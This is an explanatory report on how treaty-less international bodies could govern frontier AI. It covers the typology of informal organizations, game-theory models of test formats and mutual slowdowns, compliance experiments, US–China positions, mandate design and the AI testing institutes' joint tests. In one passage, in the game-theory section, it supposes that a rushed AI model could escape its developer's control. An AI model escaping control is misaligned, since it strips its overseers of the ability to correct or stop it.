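# International cooperation on frontier AI without a founding treaty: what makes it work and how to design a body for it

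## What a body without a treaty is, and which ones exist for frontier AI

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. The best-known international organizations are founded on treaties, such as the United Nations Charter and the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many others are treaty-less bodies, which are standing international bodies founded on a declaration, charter, statement of intent or similar document instead of a treaty. Two examples are the Financial Action Task Force, which writes standards against money laundering, and the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on how much capital banks should hold. Both have shaped national law across much of the world for decades.

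Most of today's international cooperation on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) also takes this form. The governments that host the developers of these models, above all the United States and China, compete over the technology but face some of the same dangers from it. Whether a body without a treaty can do useful work between these governments depends first on what such bodies are and why governments set them up.

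### From ad hoc meetings to treaty organizations

The political scientists Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal developed the most widely used classification of international institutions. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (2020) places them on a range from anarchy, with almost no institutions, to supranational organizations with powers similar to a state's. Ad hoc conferences are near the anarchy end because participants don't expect to meet again.

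A step up is the informal intergovernmental organization. By their definition, three or more states send high-level representatives, share explicit expectations without a treaty, and meet repeatedly without a secretariat (permanent staff who answer to the body and not to a single member). The Missile Technology Control Regime is an example. Its 35 members apply a common export policy to an agreed list of missile equipment, though none is legally obliged to. Formal organizations are higher up and have both a ratified treaty and a permanent secretariat.

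Many bodies fall in between. The Asia-Pacific Group has a secretariat but no treaty, while the Euro-Group has had a treaty but no secretariat since 2009. The Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee are like the Asia-Pacific Group, because each has permanent staff hosted by a larger organization. Classifying these bodies takes judgment. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, an early draft of Vabulas and Snidal's typology (2011), used the Basel Committee as an example of the informal type, and their later dataset comes with 235 documented borderline cases. "Treaty-less body" is therefore the wider term, covering any standing body without a founding treaty, whether or not it has a secretariat.

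The 2020 dataset lists 149 informal organizations since 1815, almost all of them recent. The first was the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers managed the aftermath of the Napoleonic Wars, and only two more were formed in the nineteenth century. The number of informal organizations began to grow rapidly in the 1980s and was still rising when Vabulas and Snidal wrote. Formal organizations, by contrast, multiplied after 1945 and levelled off in the 1990s.

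Informal bodies also tend to last. In 2017, 130 of the 149 still existed in some form. Of these, 94 had stayed purely informal, with an average age of 19 years. The other 36 had formalized, 21 by adding a secretariat, 4 by adding a treaty and 11 by adding both. The remaining 19, or 13 percent, had ended without a replacement. By comparison, the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 178 of 528 formal organizations, or 34 percent, had ended.

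That comparison makes informal bodies look more durable than they are. Vabulas and Snidal point out that these bodies are younger and have had less time to die. They also concede that their dataset may favour bodies established enough to leave a record. A search through yearbooks and websites would miss a forum that met four times in 1962 and then stopped. The dataset also excludes networks of lower-level officials who handle technical matters without authority to make broad political commitments. Governments do much of their joint work on AI testing through such networks, so the survival figures are a poor guide to how long a testing network will last.

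### "No treaty" and "non-binding" are different things

Two questions often get run together: what kind of document founded a body, and whether the things it agrees on bind its members.

A body can be an international organization in law without a treaty. The International Law Commission, the UN panel of jurists that codifies international law, adopted a definition in 2011 that includes organizations founded by a treaty or by another instrument governed by international law, as long as they have their own legal personality. Legal personality is the capacity to hold property, sign contracts, employ staff and appear in court in one's own name. Interpol, whose constitution no parliament ratified, is the usual example. Specialists classify these cases differently. Vabulas and Snidal list the Arctic Council and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) among the bodies that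 gained both a treaty and a secretariat, although the Arctic Council rests on a 1996 declaration and the OSCE's members have never agreed on a treaty that would give it legal personality.

"Non-binding" describes commitments, and it is a poor guide to their importance. Vabulas and Snidal note in their draft that the Basel Committee's conclusions have no legal force. National authorities carry them out through their own statutes and regulations, so a bank that ignores the resulting capital rule breaks its own country's law. Conversely, states can found an organization by treaty and oblige themselves to very little beyond belonging to it.

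### Why governments choose this form, and what they give up

Informal organizations are more likely than formal ones to deal with security, where the stakes are highest. 32 percent of them do, compared with 4 percent of formal organizations. Vabulas and Snidal explain that governments keep their freedom of action when they make no legal commitment and create no independent bureaucracy. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, has no legal status, headquarters or staff, and each government decides case by case whether to take part in an exercise. Its membership has grown sevenfold since then, and members have made significant seizures.

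Informal bodies also offer secrecy. They usually hold no recorded votes and leave little on paper, so officials can speak frankly about matters they would not put in a public file. They are quick to set up and easy to revise, since nobody has to reopen a text that dozens of parliaments approved. AI capabilities change within months, so it helps if the users of a test protocol can rewrite it at their next meeting.

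American constitutional law gives presidents another reason to avoid treaties, since what US law calls a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents can avoid that vote with executive agreements, which still bind the country internationally, or avoid legal obligation altogether with non-binding agreements. Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway assembled two databases with more than three thousand non-binding agreements for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), which argues that these increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. It also found that the executive branch had not traditionally collected them centrally or reported them systematically to Congress, a gap that recent legislation only partly closes. The drawback of bypassing Congress is that a later president can drop the agreement without its approval.

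Governments that choose an informal body also give up a staff to run laboratories, inspect sites or keep a database, and a neutral party to hold members to their commitments. Informal bodies cope less well with a large membership, averaging 24 members compared with 37 for formal organizations. The secrecy that helps diplomats also keeps legislatures and the public from checking what the diplomats agreed to.

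The political scientist Charles Roger doubts that states choose the form to fit the problem, as the explanations above assume. In *The Origins of Informality* (2020), he attributes the choice to domestic politics in powerful states. Regulatory agencies there have gained autonomy and like to deal directly with their foreign counterparts, while executives who face a divided and hostile legislature look for arrangements that don't need a vote. Powerful states get the form that suits them at home, and weaker states go along with it.

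Anyone designing a new body can treat the popularity of informal bodies as some evidence that the form works, if the functional account is right. But if Roger is right, that popularity mostly reflects what was convenient for the US and a few other governments, and an informal body may well be too weak for its task from the start. Both accounts can be partly true, and the arrangements on AI give some support to each.

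### The arrangements on frontier AI in late 2026

The first five rows of the table have no founding treaty of their own. The last two are treaties, added for contrast.

| Arrangement | Founding document | Participants | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI testing institutes | Statement of intent (Seoul, May 2024) and mission statement (November 2024) | Nine states and the EU | Joint tests and common methods |
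| AI summit series | A new declaration at each summit since Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Varies with the host and the text | Political declarations, company pledges |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 governments; companies that volunteer | Company reports on risk management, which the OECD publishes |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | All UN members; 40 experts on the panel | Intergovernmental talks, scientific assessments |
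| US–China dialogue on AI | Statements by the two governments, September 2026 | Two states | Talks on AI risks |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Treaty, open for signature since September 2024 | European and other states, and the EU | Legal duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty, signed July 2026 | 38 signatories | Standards, open-source support, capacity building |

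Few of these match the textbook type. The summits come closest, because ministers and heads of government meet repeatedly and employ no common staff. The G7 is a classic informal organization and uses OECD staff for its reporting scheme, a common way to get administrative help without creating a bureaucracy. The testing network operates at the level of technical officials. The UN dialogue and panel have no treaty of their own but are part of an organization that has one. The US–China dialogue does not meet the 2020 definition, which requires at least three participants, although the 2011 draft counted arrangements between two states.

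The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) called it the first legally binding global treaty on AI. Of the eleven signatories from Albania to Liechtenstein in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, including Canada, Israel and Japan, only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* says the convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications. Governments that want to act quickly could see this delay as a reason to cooperate without a treaty.

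### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed this organization in July 2025. It differs legally from the summits and dialogues that news reports often list alongside it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

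The signatories' next steps show that they regard the agreement as a treaty, because states do not ratify declarations. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified it on 6 November, in a decision published in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, as Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported.

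It is less clear whether the treaty had entered into force by the end of November 2026. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to the decree. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that on 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify and described the organization as still being set up.

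The original signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Malaysia and Serbia; RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) names all 29. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counts twelve Asian and ten African countries among them. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by November the spokesman put the total at 38. The United States has not signed. The camps overlap a little, since Kenya also belongs to the testing network and Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe convention.

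Most of the organization's work does not concern frontier risk. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the organization's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software, and includes promoting safe and trustworthy AI among its broader aims. The Chinese spokesman stressed practical cooperation with the Global South. The organization is the only new one based on a treaty, and it includes only one of the two main frontier hosts.

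Its legal form is nonetheless a small test of the two explanations above, though there are too few cases to separate them. China ratified in under four months and Russia needed only a government decree, whereas an American president would have had to find 67 votes in a full Senate. Governments with easy ratification chose a treaty, while the arrangements that include the United States mostly did without one, as Roger's account would predict. The functional explanation also fits, because an organization with a headquarters and a development programme needs premises, staff and contracts, while testing institutes that compare methods can manage without them.

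### Four conditions, and what "effective" means

Advice on building such bodies commonly names four conditions: the members have common interests, the body has a clear mandate (a written statement of what it is to do, for how long and with what outputs), the members share values, and the body has legal standing. There are awkward cases for each, though all four sound sensible. Basel Committee members share a general interest in sound banks but have different concerns. The Vabulas and Snidal draft gives the example of Switzerland, which hosts international banking, and Saudi Arabia, which exports oil. The Shanghai Five, a forum of China, Russia and three Central Asian states, settled border disputes among members whose differences ruled out deeper commitments. The Proliferation Security Initiative seizes cargo without any legal standing. The parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention,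 by contrast, did emphasize shared values. Its preamble, in the Slovak text (*Rámcový dohovor Rady Európy o umelej inteligencii a ľudských právach*), says that cooperation should extend to other states with the same values. A body that includes both the United States and China cannot start from shared values.

Whether a condition is necessary depends on what the body is supposed to achieve, and "effective" has three meanings that are easy to confuse. In the weakest sense, the body produces outputs, such as a standard, a report or a joint test. In a stronger sense, members behave differently because of it. In the strongest sense, it reduces the risk itself. The Missile Technology Control Regime produces a control list. It changes behaviour when a member refuses an export licence it would otherwise have granted, and it reduces risk when a missile programme stalls for lack of parts. An AI body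 might produce a common test for dangerous capabilities, which might lead a developer to delay a release and so prevent an accident.

Evidence gets scarcer at each step. Anyone can count reports, but to show that a body changed behaviour, one has to guess what the government or company would have done anyway, and a disaster that did not occur leaves no record. Longevity is no substitute for any of the three, because a forum can meet every year for decades and change nothing.

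## Checking whether the members' interests overlap enough

Common interests come first among the four conditions because no later design choice can replace them. A good voting rule won't help governments that want opposite things. But governments can share an interest in one task and not in another. Washington and Beijing might both want early warning of an AI accident while disagreeing about who should be free to train the next model. A designer therefore has to check, for each task, whether every government would rather have all of them do it than none, and whether any government would gain by quietly dropping out while the others carried on.

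### A common test format is a coordination problem

Suppose two states each test AI models for dangerous capabilities. State 1 has built its software around format A and State 2 around format B, and neither can use the other's results until they agree on one format. The table gives each state's payoff, with State 1's first. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | State 2 uses A | State 2 uses B |
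|---|---|---|
| **State 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **State 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the states settle on format A, State 2 has to rewrite its software and gets 2 instead of the 3 it hoped for. It still won't go back to B on its own, because that would leave it with nothing. This is a coordination problem, so once the states have an arrangement, none of them gains by breaking it. They may argue for a long time over which format to use, but afterwards they need no inspectors or penalties, and a treaty would add very little.

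### A mutual slowdown is a collaboration problem

Suppose the same two states consider slowing the training of their most capable models, to give both more time to make them safe. Each can keep its word (restrain) or secretly train at full speed (cheat).

| | State 2 restrains | State 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State 1 cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

State 1 does better by cheating whatever State 2 does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if State 2 restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if State 2 cheats. State 2 faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. A joint declaration does not change these payoffs, so each state still does better by cheating. Game theorists call this situation a prisoners' dilemma. It is the standard model of a collaboration problem, in which all gain from restraint but each gains more by cheating while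 the others hold back.

But these numbers are a guess about what governments believe, and small changes to them produce a different game. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) sets out the main variants. If State 1 expects to win an open race, it may value the race at 4 and mutual restraint at 3. Oye calls this Deadlock. Monitoring can't help, because State 1 doesn't want the deal even if State 2 keeps it perfectly. But if State 1 thinks a rushed model could escape its own control, cheating alone may be worth only 2 to it. Mutual restraint is then its best outcome, and it will hold back for as long as it trusts State 2 to do the same. This is Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. In Harmony, each state would cooperate whatever the others did, so no international body is needed. Much of the disagreement about an "AI race"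 is over which of these games governments are in.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to sorting issues into one type or the other. He pointed out that in nearly every agreement, states first bargain over terms and then face the temptation to cheat. Before any state can break a slowdown agreement, the states have to agree on how much computing power it allows and for how long. Designers can still sort issues by which stage will be harder.

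Fearon's model also has an awkward result. The more governments care about the future, the easier an agreement is to enforce, but the longer they hold out for better terms, because they will have to live with those terms. If they don't settle at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − x + y))

where x and y are what State 1 would get from its own preferred deal and from State 2's, on a scale from 0 to 1, r is the yearly rate at which both discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what each loses per year without a deal. With x = 0.6, y = 0.4 and both costs at 1, the states take about 1.4 years to agree if r is 5 percent and about 7 years if it is 1 percent. For the same reason, governments agree faster on something that won't last long. A designer could propose a test format for only a year or two, so that the side that loses the argument can soon reopen it.

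### How quickly members must catch cheating

States that deal with each other repeatedly can do better than they would in a single round of the slowdown game, because a state that cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other cheats, then races for good. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next period compared with this one. Let k be the number of periods before the other side detects the cheating and responds.

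A state that always restrains gets 3 in every period, which is worth

3 / (1 − d)

A state that cheats gets 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that, which is worth

(5 × (1 − d^k) + 1 × d^k) / (1 − d)

Restraint holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or

d^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

d must be at least 0.50 if the other side answers after one period, 0.71 if it takes two periods, and 0.84 if it takes four. Fearon has the same condition in continuous time, where the discount rate multiplied by the detection lag can't exceed a fixed limit. For these payoffs, the limit is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

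The weight d reflects both a government's patience and the chance that retaliation will still matter in the next period, which may be fairly low in AI. Suppose a government thinks that in any quarter there is a one-in-five chance of somebody gaining a lead that the other side can't make up. Then even if the government is perfectly patient, its d is only 0.8 per quarter. Since 0.8^3 is 0.51 and 0.8^4 is 0.41, restraint holds if the other side detects and answers cheating within nine months, and fails if it needs a year. This calculation overstates how well restraint holds, because it ignores the possibility that the cheater ends up with the lead.

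A designer can also change the payoffs. A milder limit might reduce the payoff from cheating alone from 5 to 4, though it also achieves less. The condition then drops to d^k ≥ 0.33, and a government whose rival takes four periods to respond needs a d of 0.76 instead of 0.84.

The model's assumptions fail in several places, mostly in ways that make restraint harder. It holds the payoffs constant, but a lead in AI may grow. If a cheater could expect 3 or more per period even after the other side resumed racing, d^k would have to be 1 or more, and no amount of patience would be enough. The model also leaves out mistakes. Under its harsh rule, a single false alarm ends the agreement forever, and evidence of a secret training run will often be ambiguous. Both states get the same deal in the model, but Fearon shows that unequal agreements are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse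 deal has more reason to leave. A slowdown that froze the present ranking of developers would be unequal from the start. The model also treats governments as the players, although companies do most of the training. One omission works in the other direction. Governments deal with each other on many matters, so they can also answer cheating with tariffs or export controls.

### Good compliance may mean that little was asked

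Governments keep most of their international agreements, usually without any threat of punishment, and some lawyers and political scientists have concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, disagreed, comparing this reasoning to judging school orchestras by their mistakes without asking how hard the music was. Governments tend to choose agreements they can keep. Compliance figures don't measure an agreement's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

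In their model of a tariff agreement, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods can support a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to suspend it forever can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Their arms control cases mostly fit. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze launchers for land-based missiles when the Americans had none under construction. The second allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more and had the worst compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. American officials knew or suspected some of the Japanese violations, but domestic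 politics kept them from responding, so k in the repeated game was long even where detection was not the problem.

The treaties that cut missiles and conventional forces in Europe around the end of the Cold War are harder to explain. Downs and colleagues admit that these treaties were deep and had few enforcement provisions, but argue that the cuts look deep only by comparison with a Soviet state that was disappearing. Their argument is fair, though it also makes their claim difficult to refute.

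This argument casts doubt on the success of AI bodies, since the evidence for it is often of this kind. If every testing institute adopts a protocol that it was about to write anyway, full compliance doesn't show what would happen if the protocol required a developer to delay a release. A designer can guard against misreading compliance by writing down, before talks begin, what each member would do without the body. A small change from that baseline is fine for a test format, since the benefit comes from everyone doing the same thing, but for a slowdown it means that nobody slows down much.

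### An unknown danger point makes restraint harder

If racing past a certain point would ruin everybody, fear of that disaster might be enough to keep members from cheating. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. They played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of a game.

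Each student could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Each member of the group received €0.05 for every chip in the pool. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member suffered a large loss. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, and everyone knew that neither was binding. In two versions of the experiment, the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. In the other two, it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerized wheel picked the number after everyone had contributed.

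| Threshold | Loss per player if missed | Groups that avoided it | Average pledge per player | Average chips bought by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 14.7 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 14.4 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 15.8 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 15.5 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when the students didn't know the threshold at which disaster would begin, and their pledges became nearly worthless, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did no harm. When the students knew the threshold, 98 percent of them contributed at least what they had pledged. When they didn't, they pledged slightly more, but 82 percent (75 percent in the last version) contributed less than they had pledged.

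When the threshold is known, the students face a coordination problem. If it is 150 and everyone else pays a fair share, a student who holds back five €1 chips saves €5 but loses €15. When they know only that the threshold is between 100 and 200, they face a prisoners' dilemma again. Each chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 return, the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1, while the group of ten gains €2.

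In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested with 500 students how much uncertainty about a disaster threshold makes cooperation collapse. Their model predicted collapse when the range of possible thresholds was about 16 chips wide. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups contributed enough to guarantee avoiding the disaster. When it lay between 140 and 160, or in any wider range, none did. The share of students who kept their pledges fell from 80 percent in the narrowest range to 18 percent in the widest.

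Repeated play seems to soften this. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play ten rounds, so players could see what the others were giving. Ninety percent of groups raised $120 when they knew this was the threshold, compared with 30 percent when it could be anything up to $240. Of the groups that learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132, 70 percent raised $120. With only ten groups per version, the improvement from 30 to 70 percent was not statistically significant.

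Nobody knows where the danger point is in AI either. The uncertainty is probably worse than in the laboratory, where the students knew the range and had no doubt that the disaster was real. These experiments are a good reason not to rely on shared fear to hold a slowdown together, and to be sceptical of pledges made under it.

These experiments don't show how likely a real slowdown is to fail. Anonymous students with equal funds are a poor stand-in for two governments that host most frontier development and can retaliate against each other. Group size also matters, because each player in a group of ten gets a tenth of the benefit of its own restraint, while each of two equal players would get half.

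Better tests might reduce the uncertainty about where the danger point lies, but the 2014 results suggest they would have to reduce it a great deal. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead. One way is to restrict trade with countries that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol did to protect the ozone layer. (Downs and colleagues thought that protocol shallow, partly based on Barrett's own earlier work.) The other is to set a technical standard that becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, as with rules for oil tankers. A standard looks easier than trade restrictions for a body without a treaty. If enough large markets accepted the same safety test, developers would want to pass it to sell there.

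### What the governments say they want

At the United Nations in September 2025, the United States and China took nearly opposite positions on AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called existential risk an "ideological fixation". His government wanted to make American technology the world's standard through exports. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for governments to develop norms by consensus and criticized technological barriers, a clear reference to American export controls. CSIS sees the Chinese position as a way to dilute American influence and win favour with developing countries, which mainly wanted infrastructure and skills.

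Other Western governments generally supported the UN dialogue and wanted independent experts to run its scientific panel, while many developing countries wanted states to shape it. But a government can support a dialogue without wanting rules. According to an analysis by Chatham House, a London think tank, the EU is moving away from safety and towards competitiveness, and middle powers worry so much about access to frontier technology that they have become less keen on strict governance.

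Anton Leicht concludes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no major power has an incentive to offer terms the others could accept. The United States can regulate its own developers and wants nothing from other countries on AI itself. Verification would expose model weights and training methods that both great powers guard closely. Countries that followed a Chinese initiative would risk losing access to American chips and models. Middle powers have neither the leverage nor the expertise to push a scheme of their own.

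Leicht thinks that even a well-balanced deal would fail during the negotiations, because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. Talks that began with deepfakes or jobs would have to start over once leaders saw AI as a security issue. He expects narrow agreements in reaction to crises, and wants specialists to have proposals ready when those crises happen. He does not see international AI governance as a coordination problem that a clever design would solve.

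This is a strong case against tasks that require inspectors inside a laboratory, but a weaker one against other tasks. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), which doesn't address Leicht, argues that governments could agree on shared terminology, comparable risk classes, compatible incident reports and multilingual test methods by 2027 despite rising tension. None of these requires access to model weights. But Chatham House expects the benefits mainly among countries outside the US–China rivalry, so this answers only part of Leicht's argument.

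The US–China dialogue announced in September 2026 is more direct evidence against Leicht's view, since Washington agreed to discuss AI risks with Beijing a year after Kratsios's speech. But Leicht had left room for bilateral deals, and a dialogue is not yet an agreement. He also says he is no expert on China and leaves its internal incentives aside, so his claim about "no major power" rests mostly on his analysis of the United States.

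Leicht's own list of likely crises includes AI-assisted pathogens, cyberattacks and the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors. These would harm both the US and China, so the two countries have some shared interest in preventing them now. Leicht would answer that governments rarely act to prevent harm before they feel it, and his example of the Washington Naval Treaty, which was signed only when Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race, supports this.

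Even if Leicht and Downs are both right, the feasible tasks can still be useful, because shallow tasks can make deeper ones easier. Common test methods help two governments agree on what a model can do, and an incident channel lets them ask questions early. Both could shorten k, though they wouldn't help in a Deadlock, where one government prefers racing to cooperating.

### Sorting the candidate tasks

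The table sorts six tasks that a frontier AI body might take on. The degree of overlap is a judgement about the interests of the United States and China, because together they can determine whether most of these tasks succeed or fail.

Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals looks the most promising of the harder tasks. Neither government gains if such a group gets help with a pathogen, and a state that cheats mostly saves its developers only the cost of safeguards. The main difficulty is open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Chatham House describes other countries as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. A rule against publishing certain weights would therefore probably hurt China more than the United States, and by Fearon's reasoning that imbalance would make the rule harder to enforce.

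| Task | Type of problem | US–China overlap | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Coordination | High | Each side prefers its own definitions |
| Test methods | Coordination on the format; collaboration once members must share results | High for formats, moderate for results | Results reveal what a rival's models can do |
| Incident warning | Coordination on the channel; collaboration on candour | Moderate to high | The side that reports exposes a weakness while the other may stay silent |
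| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors | Collaboration, with a fairly small reward for cheating | Moderate to high | Open-weight models, and uneven costs |
| Release standards | Collaboration, unless access to large markets depends on meeting them | Low to moderate | A lax state's developers reach customers first |
| Limits on training | Collaboration at best; Deadlock if either side expects to win the race | Low | Slow detection, an unknown danger point and a large reward for cheating |

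## Writing a mandate the members can carry out

Two governments that want a common test for dangerous capabilities still have to write down who will do what, and by when. In a body without a founding treaty, this mandate is often only a page or two of intentions. Officials return to it whenever a member complains that some work is outside the body's remit. Loose wording makes the mandate easier to sign, but it can also give members grounds to refuse work later.

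### Seven choices

A mandate must specify the body's subject, outputs, powers, duration and relationship to other bodies, the date members will review it, and who may change it.

A narrow subject keeps the work to areas where members' interests overlap. The United States and China might both accept work on test formats, but either might stay away if the same document mentioned training limits. A wide subject can cover new dangers as the technology changes. A mandate written for chatbots in 2023 would not have covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and act by using software tools. A wide subject also gives members something to trade, since a government that gives way on test formats can ask for better incident warnings in return. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests that the network take up only topics that are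 urgent, that suit the institutes' skills and on which the institutes achieve more together than apart. The last condition excludes much model testing, which an institute can do well alone.

If members name the outputs in advance, staff know what to work on and outsiders can check whether those outputs were delivered. Listing only activities, such as "sharing information", lets members respond to surprises and avoid having to write a report in 2028 only because they promised it in 2026. Governments like these open-ended lists, partly because there is no specific output they can fail to deliver.

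Most governments will join a body that only advises, and developers may talk to it more freely. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, suggested in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that the EU AI Office might struggle to win companies' trust because it also enforces the EU's AI Act. But advice is weakest when a finding embarrasses a member, and a body that needs that member's consent to publish will rarely publish such findings. This hardly matters if the body is agreeing on a test format, but a body overseeing a slowdown would need at least the power to ask for records and publish their contents.

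A short mandate is easier to agree on, as Fearon's model suggests. It also forces members to decide, each time it expires, whether the body is worth keeping. The Financial Action Task Force worked under fixed-term mandates for thirty years before ministers made its mandate open-ended in 2019. But few good engineers will move for a job that may end in eighteen months, and a body with a two-year mandate may spend half that time setting up. A review date is milder than an expiry date, since the body survives even if the review ends in deadlock. For AI, a yearly review of the test methods seems about right, but reviewing the whole mandate that often would let each new government reopen every bargain its predecessor made.

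CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) pointed out that the same few officials with AI expertise also serve the G7, the OECD, the UN and the standards organizations, so members save time by writing down what they will leave to other bodies. Some overlap is still useful, because a strict division of labour would prevent governments from carrying on in a smaller group if talks at the UN stalled.

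If only ministers acting together can change the mandate, small members know what they have joined. If technical officials can change it, the body keeps up with the technology but may drift from what ministers approved. Members can also let ministers control the subject and powers while officials control the methods.

### The testing network, from Seoul to San Francisco

The governments that set up the network of AI testing institutes left most of these choices open. At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten states and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and listed steps that "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring AI harms and safety incidents, and building evaluations and datasets together.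 CSIS noted that they had set no specific goals or mechanisms, and urged the members to agree on deliverables and timelines at their first meeting. The membership was also unsettled. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not among the ten initial members that the United States announced that September, which included Kenya, a country that had not signed.

The ten members met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as the first chair. Their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It qualifies each one with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". It omits incident monitoring, which the leaders had mentioned in Seoul.

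The members did agree at the meeting on six qualities of a good risk assessment, such as transparency and reproducibility, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency. Governments and foundations also committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content. Of this, $3.8 million was to come from USAID, the American aid agency, which the next administration closed the following July.

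### What the joint tests found

The network's best-known work is a set of joint testing exercises, of which it published three in nine months.

| Exercise | Models (cybersecurity strands aside) | Languages | Subject | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in the multilingual part | Academic knowledge, invented answers, multilingual ability | US, UK, Singapore |
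| Multilingual, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Five kinds of harm; cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, UK |
| Agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models, one with closed and one with open weights | 9 | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information; cybersecurity | Singapore, UK |

In the pilot, the American institute found that Llama did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The testers also learned that small differences in method could change the scores, and spent most of their later effort on this problem.

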